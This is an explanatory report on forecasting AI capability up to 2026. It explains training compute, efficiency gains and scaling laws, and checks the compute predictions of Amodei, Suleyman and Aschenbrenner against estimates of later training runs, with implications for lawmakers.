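# Forecasting AI capability up to 2026 and the uncertainty lawmakers face

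## What is being forecast when people forecast AI capability?

AI capability forecasting estimates what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at a future date, and how likely each outcome is. Companies use these forecasts to decide how many chips and data centres to pay for. Legislators need them because a law takes time to pass and then stays in force for years, so its drafters are partly writing for systems that do not exist yet. The field is young. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed its methods for the American research organisation RAND and found a shortage of forecasts whose target dates had passed, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the people making new ones.

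They also traced much of the disagreement between forecasters to definitions. Two people can argue about "AI progress by 2030" when one means data centres and the other means unemployment, so more specific terms are needed.

### Training, compute and benchmarks

A general-purpose AI system is built around a model, a program that uses a huge number of adjustable values (its parameters) to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train the model by running enormous quantities of text, images and other data through it while an algorithm, rather than a person, gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments on AI safety, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training gives the model its broad base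 of knowledge and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so it loses the label as better ones appear.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Training takes so many that people write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude.

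Developers often keep the figure to themselves, and outsiders then have to work it out. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that maintains a large public database of AI models, sets out its methods in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. One is to count the operations. For the usual kind of language model the rule of thumb is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data.

The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four to work out how each parameter should change. The other method multiplies training time by the speed of the hardware. ImageGPT, a model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 chip-days to train on a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. Training runs fall well short of peak speed, so Epoch AI assumed 30% of it. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds a day, 125 trillion operations a second and 0.3 gives 8.1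 × 10^21 FLOP. The largest runs have since passed 10^26 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much.

These figures for training compute are estimates. When a developer reports the details, Epoch AI treats its figure as accurate to within a factor of 3 in either direction. When Epoch AI has to guess at the hardware and training time, as it did for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, the margin grows to a factor of about 31.

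A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of PhD-level science questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, so researchers can track progress over several years even as individual tests become too easy for newer models.

A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double; something that grows fivefold each year doubles about every 5.2 months. A median forecast is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. A 90% confidence interval is a range that should contain the true value about nine times in ten, if the method behind it is sound. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), whose forecast runs to 2028, gives a median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. The interval is more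 useful than the median to a regulator who must staff an office to supervise those models.

### Inputs, capability and consequences

Forecasts of "AI progress" can be about inputs, measured capability, or consequences. Inputs are the chips, money, electricity, and compute that go into AI development. Measured capability is how well models do on tasks under test conditions, expressed as a benchmark score or as the length of task a model can finish. Consequences are the effects on the world, such as economic growth, lost jobs, or deaths in an attack planned with AI help. People often switch between these, usually by citing evidence about inputs to support a conclusion about consequences.

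Knowing the inputs is not enough to predict capability, because methods change. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same performance with less compute, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. They also note that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of benchmarks.

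A larger surprise came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and so use more compute each time they are used. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 version), the best score on the capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Epoch fits a single growth rate to training compute since 2020. So a forecaster in 2023 who knew exactly how much training compute future models would use could still have badly underestimated their scores.

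Capability does not determine consequences either. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which models tend to do better in tests than in actual use. One cause is contamination, where test questions get into the training data and the score then partly reflects memory. Another is that tests leave out some of what real work requires. In one study, an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The gap had not closed by November 2026, when Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*.

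Even a model that could do the whole job would change little until people used it. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when widely used products include it; and when society measurably changes. They cite electricity, which American factories adopted two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster than wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that delay may be a poor guide to AI. The distinction still explains how a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

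Some harms can occur before a technology is widely adopted. An economy has to adopt a technology before it grows richer from it, whereas a weapon needs only one capable group with access. Sarma and colleagues conclude that safety and security measures should be based on capability, since a dangerous ability can matter before many people have it, while labour policy can wait for signs in the economy. Even with access to a capable model, an attacker also needs materials, skill and intent, and has to get past any safeguards and defences. Benchmark scores do not measure most of these factors.

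### How small errors compound

Inputs are the easiest of the three to forecast, but even their uncertainty grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Even a small error in that rate compounds with each year of the forecast.

| Years of growth | At 4 times a year | At 5 times a year | At 6 times a year |
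|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 64 | 125 | 216 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 15,625 | 46,656 |

The high rate is 1.5 times the low one, so after *t* years the high result is 1.5^*t* times the low result. That is 3.4 times after three years and 11.4 times after six. A forecaster who is sure of the growth rate to within a fifth still has a six-year forecast that ranges from about 4,100 to about 46,700.

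How much this error matters depends on the question. Training compute would reach 15,625 times its present level in six years at the middle rate, just under seven at the slow rate and about five and a half at the fast rate. A very large error in the amount of compute can therefore correspond to a modest error in the date. This makes forecasts more useful to a legislator who wants to know roughly when models will cross a given threshold than to one who wants to know how large they will be in a given year.

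The range of 4 to 6 is somewhat narrow for a forecast, because it describes only how well the past growth rate is known. Carrying it forward assumes that growth continues at one steady rate, and leaves out the chance that money or electricity runs short. The range also depends on which years are included. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the period since February 2022 alone, the estimate was similar, at 4.4, but the interval was 1.5 to 11.8. Compounded over three years, that interval runs from a threefold increase to a more than 1,600-fold one. The narrower interval from the longer record is a sound basis for a forecast only if the earlier years are still a guide to the new ones.

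Each further step in the argument adds its own error. Effective compute, for example, is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If compute grows 4 to 6 times a year and efficiency grows 2 to 6 times a year, effective compute grows by a factor of roughly 500 to 47,000 over three years. Both rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme together, so a proper 90% interval would be narrower, but still far wider than the interval for compute alone. Translating effective compute into a test score, and a test score into a harm, would add more error.

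### Trends, causes and experts

The simplest way to forecast is to extend a trend, assuming that whatever drove past growth will keep driving it at the same pace. The method uses data anyone can check, and it has worked for long periods. Computing power per chip, for example, doubled about every two years for five decades. But passenger aircraft speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots, although nothing in the trend up to 1960 suggested they would. Bengio and colleagues use this example to illustrate how AI progress might stall.

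Some forecasters try to do better by modelling what produces the trend. They assume that they have picked the right causes and can put numbers on them. The best-known example is a 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated when developers could afford as much computation as human-level AI might need, using the brain as one reference point. Cotra's median estimate was around 2050. As Sarma and colleagues point out, estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to the biological assumptions can move the answer by decades. But forecasters who use this approach list their assumptions openly, so a critic can say which one is wrong.

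Forecasters who ask experts assume that people who know a field well can also predict how it will develop. The formal version of this approach is expert elicitation, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) defines as a set of methods for drawing out expert judgements and combining them into probabilities. Participants in the workshop behind that paper worried that few people understand both AI development and the field where the harm would occur. For a biological weapon, such a person would need to know both machine learning and laboratory work with pathogens.

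Experts' answers also vary a great deal between surveys and between questions. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for an even chance of machines that outperform humans at every task. A year later, the median was 2047. The later survey also asked about the full automation of labour, for which the median date was 2116. Some of the 69-year difference may reflect a belief that employers adopt technology slowly, but probably not all of it does, and Sarma and colleagues count the difference among the effects of how the question is framed.

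The three methods depend on one another. Experts look at trend lines before they answer a survey, and the numbers in a causal model come from past trends or someone's judgement. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates across several methods as stronger evidence because they regard the methods as independent. That seems to overstate their independence, since the forecasts from all three would probably shift together if training compute stopped growing next year.

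The better way to check a forecast is to wait and see, which makes 2026 a useful year to look back from. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, urged a US Senate subcommittee to make policy for where the technology would be in two to three years (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He argued that growth in chips and algorithms would lead to much stronger AI skills in science and engineering, which would enable a wider range of people to mount a large biological attack. His forecast linked inputs, capability and consequences, and its three years ended in July 2026.

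## How large a scale-up was predicted by 2026, and how much of it happened?

Amodei based his warning to the senators on the claim that an AI system's power is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing by a factor of 2 to 5 each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in compute needed thanks to better methods and data, was roughly doubling every year.

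Doubling every two years means growing by a factor of about 1.41 (the square root of 2) each year. The product therefore grows by a factor of about 5.7 a year at the low end (2 × 1.41 × 2) and 20 a year at the high end (5 × 2 × 2). The gap between the two widens greatly over the two to three years that Amodei asked senators to plan for.

| Years of growth | Chips × speed | Chips × speed × algorithms |
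|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 to 10 times | 5.7 to 20 times |
| 2 | 8 to 100 times | 32 to 400 times |
| 3 | 23 to 1,000 times | 181 to 8,000 times |

The middle column shows physical compute and the right-hand column shows effective compute. Amodei forecast effective compute, though he called it "power or intelligence".

After three years, the top of his range is 44 times the bottom, so the forecast would be hard to get wrong even if a realistic range is somewhat narrower. He also left out the growth that comes from training for longer, rather than on more or faster chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to these longer runs.

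### A thousandfold in three years

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a more specific prediction on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2023. He was then running Inflection AI, a start-up with more than a billion dollars of investment. When the host asked whether companies should let anyone download their most advanced models, Suleyman said he had no objection for the models of the day but was concerned about models two to four orders of magnitude beyond them. He expected developers to be training models "1,000x larger" within three years, and Inflection alone to train one 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months.

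"Larger" could refer to a model's parameters or to the compute used to train it. Suleyman probably meant training compute, which is the more natural reading of both numbers, and he tied the Inflection forecast to "the compute that we have". A thousandfold increase in parameters, with training data growing in step, would take about a million times as much compute, because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data.

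Suleyman's forecast of a thousandfold increase in three years works out to tenfold a year, the top of Amodei's range for physical compute. Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, told senators in a written statement that the compute going into the largest models had been growing tenfold a year when researchers graphed it in the 2010s. But growth since 2020 has been closer to fivefold a year. At that rate, compute grows 125-fold in three years and takes about four years and four months to grow a thousandfold. For Suleyman's forecast to come true, the industry had to return to its earlier pace at a time when each further tenfold increase cost far more money.

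The Inflection forecast implied about 2 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute, a hundred times GPT-4's total, by March 2025. According to Epoch AI, Inflection reported 10^25 FLOP for its model Inflection-2, about half of GPT-4's total, and said that the next version used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's list of the largest models, which runs to mid-2025, has nothing bigger from the company. Suleyman had left for Microsoft by then. Inflection fell short by a factor of about 200, but its own troubles explain only part of this, because none of its richer rivals is known to have reached a hundred times GPT-4's compute by March 2025 either.

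The third forecast came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) put progress at about half an order of magnitude a year from physical compute and about the same from algorithms. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, so together the two increase effective compute about tenfold each year. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks.

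*Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* gives Aschenbrenner's projection for physical compute as another two to three orders of magnitude by 2027. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* gives his projection for effective compute as five orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 by the same year. His two annual rates alone would produce nearly five orders of magnitude between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027. That deadline is still a year away, but the annual rates are specific enough to check now.

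### The largest known training runs

GPT-4 is the natural baseline because it was the leading model when Amodei and Suleyman spoke. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandfold increase would be 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP.

That baseline is an outside estimate too, because OpenAI never published a figure. But anyone can roughly reproduce it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Suleyman (2026), in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, gives the peak speed of an A100 as 312 trillion operations a second. If the chips averaged 30% of peak speed over 95 days, the total is

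25,000 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.3 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The table compares some later models with GPT-4. Meta makes the Llama models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok. The figures are from Epoch AI unless otherwise noted.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 | Hardware and training time |
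| Inflection-2 | 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.5 times | Reported by Inflection |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 times | Parameters and training data |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 times | Hardware, training time and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 7 times | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 24 times | Epoch AI's approximate figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | not published | unknown | |
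| *Suleyman's forecast* | *2026* | *2.1 × 10^28* | *1,000 times* | |

In September 2026, at the end of the three years covered by Suleyman's prediction, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Grok 4's run was about a fortieth of the size he predicted.

Developers often give too few details to calculate a model's compute directly, so Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute implied by the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high.

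Estimating training compute from test scores fails for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how long they work on each question. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so outsiders have lost one of their main ways to estimate compute just as companies have become more secretive. Estimates based on test scores also can't be used to check whether compute predicts test scores.

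Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, differ widely. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts the figure at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times that of GPT-4. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* treats the model as a tenfold increase in pre-training.

The most important missing figure is for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT6正式发布* (2026), Caijing's report on the model's September 2026 release, describes its training run as OpenAI's largest so far, with pre-training on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site in Texas. The report does not give the type of chip or the length of the run. If OpenAI ran 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which Suleyman rates at 2,250 trillion operations a second, for 95 days at 30% of peak speed, the total would be about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Grok 4. OpenAI may have used many more chips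 or run them for longer, so this estimate is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

Some online commentators put the largest training runs of 2026 at around 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 60 times the compute used to train GPT-4. They are guessing each model's size from its price to users and the hardware its developer is thought to have. Even if they are right, the largest run was about a sixteenth of the size Suleyman predicted.

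A much larger secret run is unlikely, because there was no obvious place to do it. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete just over 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. A run 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's would have taken it about four years. Lee expected the largest site to be more than twice as powerful by the end of 2026, but such a run could still take up to two years there. The calculation assumes the 16-bit arithmetic used for GPT-4. A developer could train faster by using less precise numbers or by spreading the run over several sites, though using several sites is less efficient. The developer would have to do a lot of both to finish the run in a few months.

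xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, less than two years after GPT-4, and it was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. Its estimated training compute was 22 times that of GPT-4, which works out to growth of about fivefold a year, in line with the long-run trend. After that, the largest known training run barely grew. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year from GPT-4 onwards, it would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, more than ten times the compute used for Grok 4.

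Secrecy probably explains some of this gap, and some may come from the starting point, if GPT-4 was ahead of the trend. But given the size of the data centres, the largest training runs have probably grown more slowly since early 2025, even though Epoch AI still fits a fivefold annual rate to the whole period since 2020.

### Why physical compute fell short

Chips were too scarce for the 1,000-fold scale-up that had been forecast. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2025, was about three times as good as the A100s that trained GPT-4. At that ratio, a training run as long as GPT-4's would need about 800,000 H100s to use 100 times as much compute, and about 8 million to use 1,000 times as much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s for all purposes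 at the end of 2025.

By the same estimates, OpenAI's total had grown 17-fold in two years to reach that level. It was equivalent to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. A company can make its training runs grow faster than its stock of chips by giving each run a larger share of the chips or more time, but neither can go on for long. If the stock grows fourfold a year, the largest run can grow tenfold only if its share of the chips or its length increases two and a half times every year. OpenAI used to make each generation of GPT about a hundred times larger than the last, and You made a similar point about that habit. Doing this every two years would require ten times the capacity each year, which he considered unrealistic, though every three years might be feasible.

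Of Amodei's three growth rates, the number of chips per training run seems to be the one that fell short. Chips got faster about as quickly as he said. By the peak speeds in Suleyman's essay, Nvidia's leading chip became 7.2 times faster between 2020 and 2024, doubling about every 1.4 years. But OpenAI went from about 25,000 chips for GPT-4 to more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Doubling each year, the low end of Amodei's range, would have raised the number to about 280,000 over the three and a half years between the two releases. The number of chips in OpenAI's flagship runs therefore grew more slowly than even his low estimate, unless GPT-6 Astra used far more than 100,000.

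Companies could have put more of their chips into one training run, but most did not because they found a way to improve their models with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Developers of the reasoning models that followed rely on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

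In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could produce a model that performs equally well. Tripling post-training had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training, at about a hundredth of the cost. The saving varies between benchmarks, and Epoch AI presents the tenfold figure as a rough estimate from limited data.

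This is how GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding while probably using less training compute. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more specially designed training problems. OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

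GPT-4.5 had also been discouraging. In You's view, OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which made an even larger training run look like a poor investment. Grok 4, the largest known training run, gave no strong reason to think otherwise, since Transformer reported that it was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Post-training initially used so little compute that developers could increase it tenfold every few months without much effect on total training compute. Epoch AI expected that to end within about a year, after which tripling post-training again would nearly triple the total. It therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run ever supports this prediction.

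Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, was more pessimistic about reinforcement learning. Using benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models, he found that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. If so, better performance will increasingly require extra compute every time someone uses a model, rather than only once during training.

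Models also need chips after training. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its roughly one billion users and half to research and development. Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, but the usual figure for a model's training compute covers only the final run. Counting experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. Tracking only the largest final run therefore misses most of the growth in the industry's computing.

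They will also get the wrong idea of which models people were using. In September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, Epoch AI noted that most of the best-performing models since then had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The best models were no longer the largest. On the plainest reading of Suleyman's words, the industry was far behind even its own past trend, yet its models had improved a great deal.

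### Does effective compute close the gap?

Effective compute is meant to include that kind of improvement, but gains from better methods are much harder to measure than the number of chips. Kaplan told the senators this in 2023, in a footnote to the statement about tenfold growth.

Researchers usually take models from different years and record each one's number of parameters, amount of training data and loss, which is the model's average error in predicting a standard set of texts. They then fit a formula in which loss falls as parameters and data increase, and a later release date has the same effect as more of both. The formula gives the compute that a developer would have needed in any year to reach a given loss. If that falls from 8 × 10^23 FLOP to 10^23 in two years, for example, it has halved three times, or once every eight months.

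Epoch AI's researchers found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, and Suleyman cites the same figure. At that rate, efficiency improves by a factor of 2.8 a year and about 23 in three years, since 36 months contain four and a half halvings and 2^4.5 is 22.6. This is faster than the annual doubling in Amodei's testimony and a little slower than Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude a year.

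By this calculation, a training run of Grok 4's size using the methods of mid-2026 would have about 540 times (24 × 22.6) the effective compute of GPT-4. The choice of definition therefore changes the result more than any remaining doubt about the chips.

| Meaning of "larger" | Growth from GPT-4 to about mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical compute, largest known run | 24 times |
| Physical compute, speculative estimates of 2026 runs | about 60 times |
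| Effective compute, efficiency doubling every year | about 190 times |
| Effective compute, compute needed halving every eight months | about 540 times |
| Effective compute, efficiency growing sixfold a year | about 5,200 times |

The last three rows start from the largest known run. For algorithmic progress, they use Amodei's rate, the 2024 estimate, and the top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Efficiency would have to improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year to turn the known 24-fold increase into a thousandfold one. If the speculative figure for physical compute is right, a factor of 2.5 a year would be enough, and the eight-month halving time would bring the total increase to about 1,400-fold.

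The last three rows deserve little confidence because their efficiency rates come from older data. In a forum exchange titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a researcher involved in later work on the subject pointed out that both that work and Epoch AI's paper covered innovations only from 2012 to the first half of 2023. The eight-month figure therefore predates GPT-4's successors, and applying it to the years from 2023 to 2026 is a forecast.

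Researchers have also disputed whether a single rate can apply to models of every size. Some improvements save about the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one, while others save a larger proportion as models grow. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the main example of the second kind, because its advantage over the older recurrent networks widens as developers add compute. If a method halved the compute needed for a small model and cut it by 95% for a huge one, the efficiency gain would be twofold for the small model and twentyfold for the huge one.

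Forecasters who multiply physical compute by efficiency treat the two as separate sources of growth. If many efficiency gains appear only at large scale, slower growth in physical compute would also slow gains in efficiency. The average rate of efficiency improvement would also overstate progress for people who train small models. That matters to a regulator estimating how soon a modestly funded group could reproduce what a frontier developer can do today.

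Another difficulty is that the word "algorithmic" covers everything the formula does not otherwise explain. One participant in the forum exchange compared Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, with two openly available model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. Gopher matched their score on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, but the paper describing it contained no obvious new algorithm to explain this. Better training data is one possible explanation.

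Some later gains come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model looks very efficient, but another developer supplied much of the compute behind it. Epoch AI raises the same problem for a single company that uses a large model to write training data for a small one, because it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total.

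Reasoning models are even harder to account for in terms of effective compute. The tenfold saving in pre-training would be a very large gain in efficiency if it applied to all tasks, but its size depends on the benchmark, and part of the improvement comes from using more compute for every answer. The usual definition of effective compute leaves out this extra compute, even though a model that thinks for an hour about a mathematics problem may far outperform one with the same training that answers at once.

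With those reservations, the three forecasts differed considerably in accuracy. Amodei predicted that over three years physical compute would grow 23 to 1,000 times and effective compute 181 to 8,000 times. The largest known run is at the bottom of the physical range. Under his own assumption about algorithms, effective compute grew 190 times, which is only just inside the range, though the faster rate of improvement estimated in 2024 would put it comfortably above the minimum. He was right about the general scale of the change, but his range was so wide that this was not hard to achieve. Senators who planned for the middle of the effective range, roughly 1,200 times, would have expected more growth than most of these measures show.

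Suleyman was wrong about training compute. In the interview, he was talking about size and about how much compute Inflection had. He may have been about right if he meant something like effective compute, but nothing in the interview suggests that he did.

Aschenbrenner's growth rate for physical compute has held up best. Half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4's release implies an increase of about 56 times by September 2026, between the known increase of 24 times and the speculative one of 60. He was writing a year after the others and chose a slower rate than the fivefold annual trend. His larger projection, two to three orders of magnitude by 2027, is more doubtful because it would require a training run of between 2 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP within the next year. You's forecast did not include even a 10^27 FLOP run before 2027.

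### The next thousandfold

In April 2026, Suleyman, by then working on AI at Microsoft, made a similar forecast, predicting "another 1000x increase in effective compute" by the end of 2028. This looks much safer than the 2023 claim because effective compute also counts efficiency gains. The forecast requires growth of about 12.5-fold a year for two years and nine months. If physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, effective compute will grow about 14-fold a year, slightly faster than the forecast requires.

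In a passage about memory, Suleyman's essay uses "effective compute" in another sense, to mean the number of calculations a computer can actually perform during a training job, as opposed to its theoretical peak, which makes it a measure of physical compute. He treats better algorithms as a further gain on top of the hardware and cites the eight-month halving time as evidence. He also cites a fall of up to 900 times a year in the cost of running some models. But Epoch AI puts the annual fall at anywhere from 9 to 900 times, depending on the level of performance, and a lower cost per answer does not mean more training compute.

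If better algorithms count toward the thousandfold increase, the forecast for 2028 requires only that recent trends continue. If they don't count, it requires a run of 5 × 10^29 FLOP, which is a thousand times the largest known run and about 24,000 times GPT-4. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027. At that rate, the larger run would take the whole site almost nine years.

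## Does more compute tell us what a model will be able to do?

Amodei and Suleyman talked about compute because they expected more of it to produce more capable models. The best evidence for that link comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that give a model's loss from its size, training data or compute. Amodei co-wrote the 2020 paper that made them widely known. Scaling laws have predicted the loss of very large models well, but predicting what those models can do has been much harder. Since 2024, many of the largest gains have also come from parts of training that the original formulas leave out.

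### How a scaling law works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3. Researchers average this loss over a large amount of text that was not in the training data. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model with an average loss of 1.94 has a perplexity of about 7, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

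To find a scaling law, researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend the curve to a size that nobody has trained yet. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They plotted the losses on axes marked in powers of ten, and the points fell close to straight lines. A straight line on such a plot is a power law: each doubling of the input cuts the loss by the same percentage. They fitted three of them:

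loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

loss = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers. D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, here converted to FLOP. Each formula applies when the other inputs are not limiting the model. The large constants depend on the text and how it is split into tokens, so they have no fundamental meaning. The exponents matter more, and they are small. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a 5% cut. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies it by 1,000^−0.050, or 0.71.

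These formulas have no floor, so with enough compute the loss would get as close to zero as anyone liked. Kaplan and colleagues knew this could not be right, because text is partly unpredictable. Someone who reads "she put the keys in her" cannot be sure whether "pocket" or "bag" comes next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore added a floor when they fitted a new formula to more than 400 models:

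loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The N term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the D term is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Together, they are the reducible part of the loss.

Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a thousand times as much compute must divide the increase between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Under this fit, the best division is about 23 times as many parameters and 44 times as many tokens, which shrinks the parameter and data terms by the same proportion. The table applies this to Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results.

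| | Chinchilla | With 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 62 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^26 |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.78 |

The reducible part of the loss falls to about 35% of its earlier value, but the total loss falls by only 8%, and perplexity goes from about 6.9 to 5.9. Training the larger model would take about as much compute as Grok 4's training run. The table doesn't show whether the larger model could write a working computer program or plan an experiment.

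### How far the curves can be trusted

The advice to developers in the 2020 and 2022 papers was very different. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large with only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended making both about 3.2 times as large. Hoffmann's team attributed the difference partly to training schedules. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through training, which made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Most of the earlier models were also very small.

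Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The 2020 scaling trend had held over seven orders of magnitude, but it led developers to build models that were too large for their training data.

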